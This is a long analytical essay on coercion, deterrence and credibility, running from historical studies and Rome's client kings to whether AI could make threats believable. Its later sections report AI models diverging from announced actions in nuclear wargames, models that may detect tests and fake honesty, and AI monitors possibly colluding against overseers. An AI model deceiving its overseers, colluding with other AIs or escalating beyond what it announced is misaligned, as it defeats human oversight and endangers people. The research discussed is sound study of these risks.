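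Selection may also explain a long argument about how often deterrence works. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect it, and judged that the protector's threats had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reexamined the cases, kept ten, and found at most two successes. They excluded cases in which they saw too little evidence that both sides were serious. According to Fearon, that left them with the most determined challengers, whom warnings were least likely to stop.

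An alliance should discourage most challenges to the protected state, but a challenger that goes ahead anyway is probably determined. Alliances should therefore be associated with failed warnings. Fearon tested this prediction on Huth and Russett's data in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) and found the association.

Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, had already called tests of deterrence based on crises "so biased as to be useless". They also pointed out that researchers disagree about individual crises. The 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island held by Chiang Kai-shek's troops, is listed as a success in one study, as a failure in another, and not at all in a third. Studying every pair of states instead of crises creates the opposite problem, because most pairs never think of fighting. If an alliance seems to cut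 the risk of war by 10% across all pairs, but half of the pairs had no hostile intentions, the real reduction among the others is 20%.

A dominant power may therefore rarely need to make threats, even if the threats it does make often fail. But a low success rate doesn't show that such a power exists, since some of the states that mount no challenge may never have wanted to.

### 210 demands

Compellent threats leave better evidence than deterrent ones, because a target that complies has to do something visible. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 of them. A case qualified if one state explicitly demanded that another make some material change and threatened, in words or by moving troops, to use force if it refused.

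These rules leave out threats made in wartime, threats against rebels and terrorists, and cases where a state had already seized what it wanted. They also leave out China's 1950 warning to the United States, because American troops had not yet entered North Korea. But Sechser includes threats that may have been insincere, such as demands so harsh that the leaders making them probably hoped for a refusal. The insincerity may be obvious only in hindsight, and leaving out these cases would make threats look more reliable than they seemed at the time.

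Targets complied in full 87 times, or 41% of the time.

| Challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Displayed force or mobilized troops | 162 | 50% |
| Did neither | 48 | 12.5% |

Stronger challengers did worse, and those with a nuclear advantage did worst. Sechser's theory of reputation predicts this pattern, which also fits the argument that a state's overwhelming power makes it unsafe for others to obey it.

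Selection could also produce these numbers. A strong state probably gets many concessions without threatening anyone, because its neighbors can imagine what a refusal might lead to, and those concessions aren't in the data. If stronger challengers had won another 95 concessions this way and weaker challengers had won none, the two success rates would be equal. That is only slightly more than one concession a year for all strong states combined over the 84 years the data cover. Strong states may also ask for more, which would lower their success rate even if nobody distrusted them.

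The last two rows of the table matter for the cost of dominance. Threats without any display of force worked in only six of 48 cases, so a power that relies on words alone may not get its way. But states presumably mobilize over the things they care about most, so their success when they do may not be due entirely to the troops.

Sechser compares his 41% with two estimates for deterrent threats, 59% and 50%. The difference supports Schelling's view that it is easier to deter than to compel. Sechser calls the comparison tentative, and the 59% estimate comes from Huth, whose cases Lebow and Stein dispute. All three figures leave out the challenges and refusals that never became crises. Deterrence probably has many more such cases, so its real advantage could be much larger.

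Other estimates of how often compellence succeeds are slightly lower. In *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025), Pauly and Jessica Chen Weiss put the historical success rate at 35%, and in his book Pauly estimates that strong states prevail only a third of the time.

### The United States against weaker states

Much of this evidence mixes strong challengers with fairly ordinary ones. In *On Death Ground* (2010), the political scientist Phil Haun looks only at very unequal contests. He studied 116 cases between 1918 and 2003 and found that great powers succeeded in coercing weak states slightly more than half the time.

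Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* examines 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. The United States used brute force from the start in seven and tried coercion in the other 23. Targets resisted in about half of those 23 (roughly twelve), and about half of these failures (roughly six) ended only in war. In the rest, coercion didn't achieve the main American aims, but the United States stopped short of achieving them by force.

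Haun uses "war" only for cases in which the United States tried to take what it wanted instead of making the target hand it over. The 78-day bombing of Serbia in 1999 counts as successful coercion because the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic eventually gave up Kosovo. The four days of air strikes on Iraq in 1998 count as brute force.

The United States tried coercion twelve times after the Cold War and switched to brute force in five of those attempts: against Iraq in 1991, 1998 and 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and Libya in 2011. If only about six attempts in the whole period ended that way, perhaps one of the eleven earlier attempts did. American threats thus led to brute force more often once the country had no equal. The numbers are small, but they fit poorly with the expectation that greater superiority means less fighting. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union may have made some of these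 wars too dangerous to start, and the United States may have given up its demands instead.

Threats alone usually failed. Haun counts 19 crises in which the United States tried to get its way before using any force, and it failed in 13. Some of these targets gave in later, after limited attacks, including Milosevic and the Bosnian Serbs, though the Bosnian Serbs gave up territory only after losing it on the battlefield.

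The selection effect applies here too, since a weak state that did what Washington wanted before a crisis began isn't on Haun's list. But some of the threats failed because the government making them wanted them to fail. Shortly before the January 1991 deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, the White House feared that Saddam would comply, because his best troops would then survive to threaten his neighbors again. When Iraq started discussing peace terms in February, the United States brought its ground offensive forward.

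Haun thinks governments sometimes make demands they expect the target to refuse, because a war is easier to justify after an attempt at negotiation. These cases shouldn't count against the credibility of American threats, but they do count against the idea that a dominant power will use little force, because that idea assumes the power would rather not fight.

Haun argues that weak states resist a strong state's demands when giving in would threaten the survival of the state or its rulers. A power that can easily win a war has little reason to settle for a modest concession, so it tends to make demands of that kind. He doesn't think weak states resist mainly because they distrust the strong state's promises, since great powers have often got around that problem by bringing in other countries or trading concessions one step at a time.

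*The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), a collection edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, covers many of the same crises. Its publisher, USIP, counts at least eight cases of American coercive diplomacy after the Cold War, some of which, such as Iraq, involved several attempts. According to Richard Norton's review (2004), Art concludes that coercive diplomacy fails two times out of three. This is very close to Haun's 13 out of 19, but the cases overlap, so one figure does little to confirm the other.

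Norton also shows how much these figures depend on judgment. In Haiti in 1994, a coup leader agreed to step down after learning that an American invasion force was already on its way. That could count as a last-minute success for a threat or as a very short, almost bloodless war. Norton thinks the bombing of Serbia might have been coercive diplomacy throughout, and that the 1993 missile strikes on Iraq may have been simple revenge. In the chapter on North Korea's nuclear program, William Drennan argues that North Korea coerced the United States. With so few cases, judging two or three differently could turn a poor record into a fair one.

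### Thirteen years of war

Success rates show how often a dominant power's threats work, but not how much it fights. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) reports that the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War, or 59% of the time. That was about double the share of time it spent at war over the previous two centuries.

The Gulf War and Kosovo account for one year each. The other eleven, from 2001 to 2011, come from Afghanistan and Iraq, where American forces overthrew the government within weeks and then fought insurgents for years. American superiority had made it easy to defeat an army, but each punishment also included what came afterward, so e was very large in the formula C = K + M + qe.

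Monteiro blames the wars partly on the lack of a second great power. A weak state that quarreled with the United States during the Cold War could look to the Soviet Union for protection. Without a protector, a weak state has to defend itself, perhaps by building nuclear weapons, and the dominant power then has a reason to attack before the weapons are ready. Monteiro doesn't think withdrawal would solve the problem. *Unrest Assured* argues that if the dominant power leaves a region, nothing may hold back conflicts among the states there.

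The article was partly a reply to the political scientist William Wohlforth. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), he argued that American superiority was so great that no other major state had reason to compete for the lead, and that this removed one of the main causes of the worst wars. Wohlforth seems to accept that the United States has fought a great deal. In his introduction to a 2015 roundtable on Monteiro's later book, he asked why it had been "so prone to use military force" since the Soviet collapse.

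Another response is that years are a poor measure of war, because a year of patrols in Afghanistan counts as much as 1943. *Get Real! Chicago IR guys out in force* (2012), a Duck of Minerva blog post about Monteiro's article, brings up the work of Steven Pinker and Joshua Goldstein, who argue that war has become less deadly. Wars between states were fairly rare in this period, apart from those that involved the United States.

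Both sides could be right, because the dominant power may have fought often while most other states fought less. But the claim that American dominance prevented larger wars has the selection problem again, since nobody can count wars that didn't happen. If wars between great powers normally begin about once every 50 years, the chance of getting through 22 years without one is 64%, even if dominance makes no difference. The United States and the Soviet Union also avoided fighting each other directly for more than forty years when neither was dominant, and nuclear weapons may explain both periods.

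If dominance did prevent a great war, it may have been worth what it cost. It still wasn't dominance with little force.

### Rome's client kings

Rome is a better example of dominance with little force. Padró i Miquel and Yared use it as a historical example of indirect control. By the first century, Rome had a chain of client states and chieftaincies along its borders. It kept them compliant with subsidies, favors and the threat of invasion, and so controlled a vast territory with rather few troops.

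In *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* (1976), the strategist Edward Luttwak distinguishes force from power. Using force consumes it, because a legion guarding one river crossing can't guard another, and a legion that fights loses men. Power works through what other people perceive, so using it doesn't consume it. A legion in Syria could influence several kings at once, because each only had to imagine it marching toward his own capital.

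Suppose Rome has ten clients, and it takes one legion to put down a revolt by any of them. Guarding all ten directly would take ten legions. If each client has a 5% chance of revolting in a given year, and the revolts are unrelated, more than two will revolt in the same year only about once in 87 years, so two legions would nearly always be enough. The clients can also deal with bandits and small raids themselves, so the legions can stay together. But revolts are seldom unrelated. When two clients have already tied up both legions, a third has much less to fear because no legion is free to respond.

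Rome also had to remind people from time to time what its army could do. Luttwak's best-known example is Masada, a mountain fortress in the Judean desert where several hundred rebels held out after the fall of Jerusalem in the year 70. They posed little danger to the empire, but Rome sent a legion, which surrounded the mountain with a wall and built a huge ramp up the side. Luttwak argues that the target's unimportance made the siege useful, because it showed everyone in the East that Rome would pursue rebels anywhere, whatever the effort.

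Luttwak describes the Ottoman Empire in similar terms, in a passage that Padró i Miquel and Yared quote. The Turks had too few soldiers to hunt for rebels, so they made village chiefs and other local leaders hand them over. An occasional massacre was "an effective warning for decades". This kept q low by horrible means, and most of the harm fell on people who don't appear in the formula.

It is hard to tell how well such warnings worked. Archaeologists now think the siege of Masada took weeks, not the three years Luttwak described, so it may have taken less effort than he supposed. The warning also wore off, as Judea rebelled again in 132, about sixty years later, and Rome needed a very large army to put the revolt down. Client kings who stayed quiet left few traces in the Roman histories, which are mostly about wars and emperors. This selection effect may hide many kings who deferred to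 Rome because of its army in Syria.

Many historians doubt that Rome had a strategy of this kind. Benjamin Isaac, in *The Limits of Empire* (1990), finds little evidence that emperors planned the defense of their frontiers as a system. He argues that much of the army in the East was there to police Rome's own subjects. If so, some of the troops who look like an efficient reserve against outsiders were an occupation force, probably already busy with policing.

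Susan Mattern, in *Rome and the Enemy* (1999), points out that Roman leaders had poor maps and usually discussed foreign policy in terms of honor, insult and revenge. But she also thinks they cared intensely about inspiring terror. Her account weakens the idea that Roman planners economized on legions more than the idea that Rome practiced deterrence. An emperor who destroyed a rebellious town because he felt insulted would have frightened the neighbors as much as one who had calculated the effect.

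Client kingdoms may have kept the standing cost of Rome's army from rising further, but that cost was still large. Rome paid for about 300,000 soldiers, and by most estimates the army took more than half of the imperial budget.

The arrangement did not last either. Rome annexed Cappadocia in 17, Thrace in 46, Commagene in 72 and the Nabataean kingdom in 106, and by then it had replaced most of its important client kings in the East with governors and garrisons. Commagene had been a particularly loyal client, and its king, Antiochus IV, had sent troops to help Rome against the Jewish rebels. Two years after Jerusalem fell, the governor of Syria accused him of plotting with Parthia, Rome's main rival, and invaded. Antiochus lost his kingdom even though he refused to fight the Romans. The emperor Vespasian gave him a generous income.

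## Whether AI could make threats and promises more believable

Rome's warnings lost their effect within a couple of generations, and Antiochus, the loyal king of Commagene, was safe only as long as the emperor wanted him on the throne. An AI system might make more believable threats and promises. It wouldn't grow old or leave its position to an heir with other ideas, and people could in principle inspect the code behind its promises.

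For an AI's threats to work, its targets have to hold four separate beliefs: that the AI could carry out a threat, that it would, that it would notice a violation, and that it would leave them alone if they complied. Let c, w and s be the probabilities that a target gives to the first three, and let a be the chance it sees of punishment after complying. If c, w and s are independent, Myerson's rule makes the deterrent value of the threat proportional to

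c × w × s − a

Some invented numbers show how the beliefs interact.

| Dominant power | Could punish (c) | Would punish (w) | Would notice (s) | Punishes the compliant (a) | Deterrent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| AI that people trust | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| AI that misses most violations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| AI that people distrust | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.27 |

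The trusted AI deters more than three times as well as the state. The distrusted AI, with the same weapons and surveillance, deters slightly worse than the state.

### Whether it could, and whether it would

Most people have a rough idea of what an air force can do to a village, but they may have much less idea of what an AI can do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects AI systems and humans to disagree about their relative strength, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and partly because the two sides would analyze the same information differently. An AI could settle the disagreement by demonstrating what it can do, unless its advantage depends on surprise.

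*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict among advanced AI systems, describes how two countries that trust the same war simulator could let it decide who gets a disputed territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10, the stronger country would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting costs each side 1. War is then worth 6 on average to the stronger country and 2 to the weaker one, while a random draw using the simulator's odds is worth 7 and 3. But the weaker country might not be able to check the simulator, and it would have good reason to distrust it if the stronger country had built it.

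AI may have its biggest advantage in creating the second belief, that it would carry out its threat. Schelling's buyer had to make a bet with somebody else to show that he wouldn't raise his offer. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, points out that an AI could alter its own code instead. People can't do this, and that is often a good thing. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks us to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to make the threat binding.

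Automation may already make threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* mentions survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control. Clifton notes, however, that AI systems lack some of the signals that people evolved, such as convincing signs of anger.

### Rules that could last for a million years

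A threat is more effective if people expect it to outlive the ruler who made it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. One goal the paper mentions is enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar arrangement, in which decision-makers write a constitution, give an AGI the goal of enforcing it, and then give the AGI the power to do so.

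Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the old rules differently. An AGI institution could store its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. In a hard case, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, give that copy only the information it needed, and ask for a judgment. It could also put the question to many copies with slightly different experiences and take a majority vote.

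If eleven copies vote, each with a 1% chance of misreading the rules, and their errors are unrelated, a majority will be wrong only about once in two billion votes. But if a flaw also has a 0.1% chance of misleading every copy at once, the institution gets one vote in a thousand wrong, and adding more copies doesn't help. The paper therefore recommends voting only against drift that is effectively random. For deeper problems, it suggests testing, supervision by other AI systems and, in the extreme, halting any line of thought that might change the institution's values.

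The same institution might also be good at noticing violations. If it already dominated the economy, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, so surveillance would take only a small share of its resources. Finnveden and colleagues think it might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. Enforcing even these few limits could require a lot of surveillance, because somebody could build a weapon in almost any basement, and even rare false alarms would add up across eight billion people.

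This argument is about what is feasible. It assumes that the institution starts with uncontested power and that somebody has worked out how to give AI systems the intended goals, which the authors say nobody yet knows how to do. In its first year, an institution that will last a million years may also look much like one that will drift from its goals within ten, so those it threatens or makes promises to would have to judge from its design whether it will last.

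The methods that preserve a threat would preserve a promise equally well. An institution with the lasting goal of leaving people alone if they comply would be a much safer ruler than Vespasian, but people would still have to find out whether it really had that goal.

### Programs that can read each other

One way to check a promise is to read the code meant to carry it out. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who submit computer programs instead of choosing actions themselves, where each program can read the others before choosing an action.

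Suppose Highfield and Lowfield have an agreement about the canal, and each can keep it or cheat. Highfield's payoff is listed first in each pair.

| | Lowfield keeps the agreement | Lowfield cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Highfield keeps the agreement | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Highfield cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each village does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they both cheat and get nothing. Now suppose they both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the agreement. Otherwise, cheat." The programs match, so both villages keep the agreement and get 2. If Lowfield submitted anything else, Highfield's program would cheat, and Lowfield would get 0 at most. Neither village gains by switching, which makes this a program equilibrium. The agreement holds without a court, reputations, or future meetings between the villages.

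Those two lines of code contain a threat and an assurance, and each side can verify both before it commits. Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to punish it.

Readable programs can make a dominant power's promises believable even when the terms are poor for the weaker side. Before it built its tower, Lowfield could expect only 0.8 out of 20 from a war. If war is the worst Highfield can do, readable programs could support a deal that leaves Lowfield with 0.8 as easily as one that leaves it with 10. If Highfield became powerful enough to hurt Lowfield more, programs could support even harsher deals.

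The original program is also fragile, because one extra space in either copy would make both villages cheat. Later researchers looked for programs that respond to what another program does rather than to how it is written. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that simulate each other. If each always simulated the other, neither would ever finish, so each has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation, and otherwise it copies what its simulated opponent does. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about twenty steps on average. With three players, each simulation usually starts two more, and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

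Other programs look for proofs. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot do cooperate, although each seems to have to wait for the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) worked out how eight programs would treat each other, then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. Every population ended up fully cooperative.

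But DupocBot doesn't cooperate with everyone. It defects against CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. CupodBot still cooperates, so with the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot loses 1, even though each can read all of the other's code. People who gave a dominant AI the benefit of the doubt might be exploited in the same way.

Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much the programs could learn about each other. More transparency generally brought more cooperation, except in a few narrow ranges where transparency was low. They see this partly as a danger, because AI systems meant to check each other's work might cooperate against the people overseeing them. AI systems that could read each other might be able to rely on each other's promises, while humans, who couldn't read them, would have to guess.

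### Promises that a weaker mind can't check

Nobody can yet read a large neural network the way Highfield could read Lowfield's two lines of code. Clifton points out that even if someone could, the program they read might not be the one that acts. If two robots played Tennenholtz's game by pressing buttons, one robot's published program might output "cooperate" while its finger pressed the other button. The targets of a dominant AI would also have to check that the system they had inspected was the one controlling the drones.

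If people can't read an AI, they can test it. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it is trustworthy, meaning that it would leave people alone if they comply. A trustworthy AI always passes their test, and an untrustworthy one passes with probability g.

| Chance that an untrustworthy AI passes (g) | Chance that an AI that passed is trustworthy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 53% |
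| 1 | 50% |

The better an AI might be at deception, the less the recipients of its threats and promises learn when it passes a test of its honesty. Even a trustworthy AI can't easily show that it hasn't faked its results if it is clever enough to do so. More tests would help only if an untrustworthy AI sometimes failed them.

An AI is more likely to pass a test if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show about GPT-6 Astra, and reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

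Methods for checking whether an AI's promises are sincere may improve. Finnveden and colleagues expect that developers could test an AI in many simulated crises, and perhaps design it so that they could read its thoughts directly. But then only the developers would know whether a promise was sincere, and its targets might not trust the developers either. Clifton suggests that an AI that is becoming harder to understand might make its commitments early, while people can still verify them. That could work if the commitments also bound its more capable successors.

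A dominant AI might not need much trust if its demands were small. Suppose people who refuse a demand face a 97% chance of a punishment that does them 10 units of harm, and they see a 50% chance that the AI would punish them even if they complied. By Myerson's rule, they would still give up anything worth less than (0.97 − 0.5) × 10 = 4.7 units. If they trusted the AI more and put the second chance at 10%, they would give up anything worth less than 8.7 units. However, each new demand might make people wonder whether the demands would ever stop.

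### Targets that refuse to give in

People could also decide in advance never to give in to threats. Clifton gives a simple example in which a threatener decides whether to threaten, and a target has a policy of giving in or refusing.

| | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −10 | −2 |

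If the threatener is sure that the target will refuse, it does better not to threaten. If it is unsure, it threatens whenever the chance of refusal is below 5/(5 + x), where x is what it loses by carrying out the threat. In Clifton's example x is 2, so the chance of refusal has to be above 71% to deter the threat. That threshold would fall to 20% if x were 20 and rise to 96% if x were 0.2.

Refusal therefore protects people least from a power that can punish them while losing almost nothing itself, as an advanced AI might. Refusing also raises the target's loss from 5 to 10 whenever the AI threatens it anyway, so the policy helps only if it cuts the number of threats by more than half.

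Clifton also discusses a stranger defense called a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI negotiates for Lowfield and has modified itself to care as much about a painted stone as about the village orchard. If the stone is slightly easier to threaten, Highfield will threaten it instead of the orchard. Lowfield's AI gives in as often as before, but when negotiations fail, Highfield smashes the stone and the orchard survives. This defense relies on Highfield believing that the AI cares about the stone. People can't use it because they can't rewrite their own goals this way.

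If both sides can bind themselves, each has a reason to do it first. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about future consequences are bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and yield to any threat they believe. Each can therefore gain by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do it at the same moment, they crash.

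The two sides might fail to agree even when both are trying to be fair, because two well-known rules for fair division can give different answers. Suppose two AI systems have to divide a harvest of 100 sacks between Highfield and Lowfield, and Lowfield's barn holds only 50, so any more would rot. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each village 50 sacks. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Highfield could hope for 100 sacks and Lowfield for 50, so Highfield gets 67 and Lowfield 33.

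Suppose Highfield's AI has bound itself to fight anyone who offers it less than 67 sacks, and Lowfield's AI to fight anyone who offers it less than 50. When they meet, they discover that satisfying both commitments would take 117 sacks, and they go to war. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems in a similar situation, each of which had meant only to protect itself from bullies.

A less rigid commitment might prevent this. Clifton suggests that each side could commit to punishing the other only for rejecting a particular split, but acknowledges that this fails if the two sides pick different splits. Committing to a bargaining procedure instead might be safer. Letting each side monitor the other would make it harder to commit in secret, but it would also make commitments more useful, since a commitment does little to influence a rival who doesn't know about it.

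*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 blog post, argued that superintelligent AI would find a way to avoid such races. Within days its author had found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between commitments from ending in disaster. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem either. They are probably most dangerous between rough equals, because a dominant AI would lose much less than its targets if neither side backed down. The targets could still lose heavily, though, since they might have sworn never to obey an AI without knowing how strong it would be.

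### How current models threaten and keep their word

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises, in which they could make threats. On every turn, each model publicly announced an action and privately chose one, which could be different. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so half the time.

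Claude's record shows that threats can be reliable even when assurances are not. Announcing a level of force is both a threat to use at least that much and an implied assurance not to use more. The table separates the two, using Payne's figures.

| Severity of Claude's action | Did at least what it had announced | Did no more than it had announced |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 97% |
| Middle | 97% | 30% |
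| High | 100% | 40% |

When Claude took severe action, it never did less than it had announced, but it did more 60% of the time. Payne exaggerates this contrast by grouping turns according to what Claude did, because turns on which it went further than announced are more likely to fall into the severe groups. Even so, an opponent would have been wise to believe Claude's threats and doubt the limits it announced.

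GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. In games without a deadline, it lost every time to the other models despite having more nuclear strength, because they predicted it would hold back. With a deadline, it won six of eight games. In one of them, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it announced and predicted a conventional mobilization. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large tactical nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. People might learn just as little from several quiet years about how an AI would behave in an emergency.

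The threats mostly failed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly. In Clifton's game, threatening targets like these should be pointless. But the models kept making threats, and at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game they played.

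Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which two sides that believe each other's threats escalate faster. When Claude played itself, both sides were highly credible, and the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. But two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 played for forty turns without using a nuclear weapon, and two copies of Gemini, which trusted each other least, turned nuclear on the first turn. With only one game per model, these results are weak evidence about credibility in general. The prompts may also have encouraged aggression, since some described a leader as risk-tolerant or warned that an opportunity might not come again. The two sides were also fairly evenly matched, so the games can't show how models would treat a power they had no hope of defeating.

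Models are better at reading simple programs than at intimidating each other. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to predict whether each of 239 programs that play a repeated version of the canal game would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would presumably do better, but these were short programs in an ordinary programming language. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters, which might make Tennenholtz's idea practical even when nobody can prove what a program will do.

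Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model write programs that could read each other's code, and told some agents to deceive their opponents where it helped. The deceptive agents tried more tricks but didn't earn much more than their opponents. The programs read code mostly in the first round, then relied more on how their opponents had behaved, much as people do.

The researchers then calculated which kinds of agent would spread if the more successful ones multiplied. In a coin-collecting game, agents that maximized their own payoff took over. In the repeated canal game, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. A few honest newcomers couldn't have spread among the deceivers, even though all the agents could read each other's code.

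## Where shifting power would bring force back for a dominant AI

Even an AI whose promises everyone trusted today might not keep the peace if the balance of power kept shifting. Preventive war could become a danger at two stages. While an AI or its owner is rising, everyone else expects to lose a lot of power quickly and has a reason to attack first. Once it is dominant, it has a reason to attack any rival that might catch up. A government that expects the winner to suppress every future rival also has more reason to stop anyone from winning.

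### How fast a lead could grow

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes 50% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks.

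Suppose two developers improve at the same rate, but one is ahead. The table shows how many times longer the leader's time horizon is.

| Leader is ahead by | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 10 | 102 |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, estimate that China is about six months behind the United States. If progress sped up equally in both countries, the gap could grow from threefold to tenfold even if China stayed exactly six months behind.

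An AI's time horizon doesn't measure military power. METR (2026) warns that it doesn't even measure how long an AI can work alone, and that the estimates are rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The chance of winning a war also depends on missiles, factories and submarines, which take years to build. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal can make war disastrous for an attacker, however well the attacker's models write software.

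Nobody knows how to convert hours of programming into a chance of victory. But the estimate suggests that governments might have only months to react, which would leave little time to find allies or negotiate.

### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to stop each other from winning such a race. A rival that builds a superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate everyone else. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project either way. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

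The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by spying, then pay insiders to tamper with training data, then openly attack a data center's cooling system or power plant with malware, and later use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying data centers would be too slow to prevent this, since it could make construction take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to agree on what would trigger sabotage, allow inspections and build data centers far from cities.

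They call this deterrence, but much of it is closer to compellence, because it would have to stop AI projects that are already running. A state that stopped would need some assurance that its rival wouldn't then race ahead. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that if China sabotaged American AI while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate, so China would have to accept limits too.

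One objection is that the threat isn't credible. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim can deter sabotage with threats of its own. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

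Rivals may also not know when to act. Unlike a missile launch, an AI project can grow gradually without ever crossing an obvious line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how rivals could err by either missing a real bid for dominance or sabotaging a normal project.

Some invented numbers show how the two objections interact. Suppose a state values a continued balance of power at 50, life under a dominant rival at 5 and a nuclear war at −100. Sabotage always stops the project but has a chance r of leading to nuclear war. If x is the chance that the project would otherwise make the rival dominant, sabotage is worthwhile when

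45x > 150r

| Kind of sabotage | Chance of nuclear war (r) | Suspicion needed (x) |
|---|---|---|
| Secret hacking | 1% | 3% |
| Open cyberattack | 5% | 17% |
| Missile strike | 20% | 67% |

A government would need strong evidence before it fired missiles, but it might hack a project that was 97% likely to be harmless. The mildest kinds of sabotage could therefore become routine, like the "hassling" that can slow a rising state, and the standoff would then always involve some force.

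Good evidence may be hard to get. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Spies might steal some of that evidence but would have the same trouble interpreting it.

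Even a credible threat of sabotage might not stop a determined state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that halts its AI program ends up about as badly off as one whose program is sabotaged, because it loses the program either way. If dominance is worth 100 and trying for it uses resources worth 10, the state should try unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time. They also fear that each side's anxious watching of the other would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

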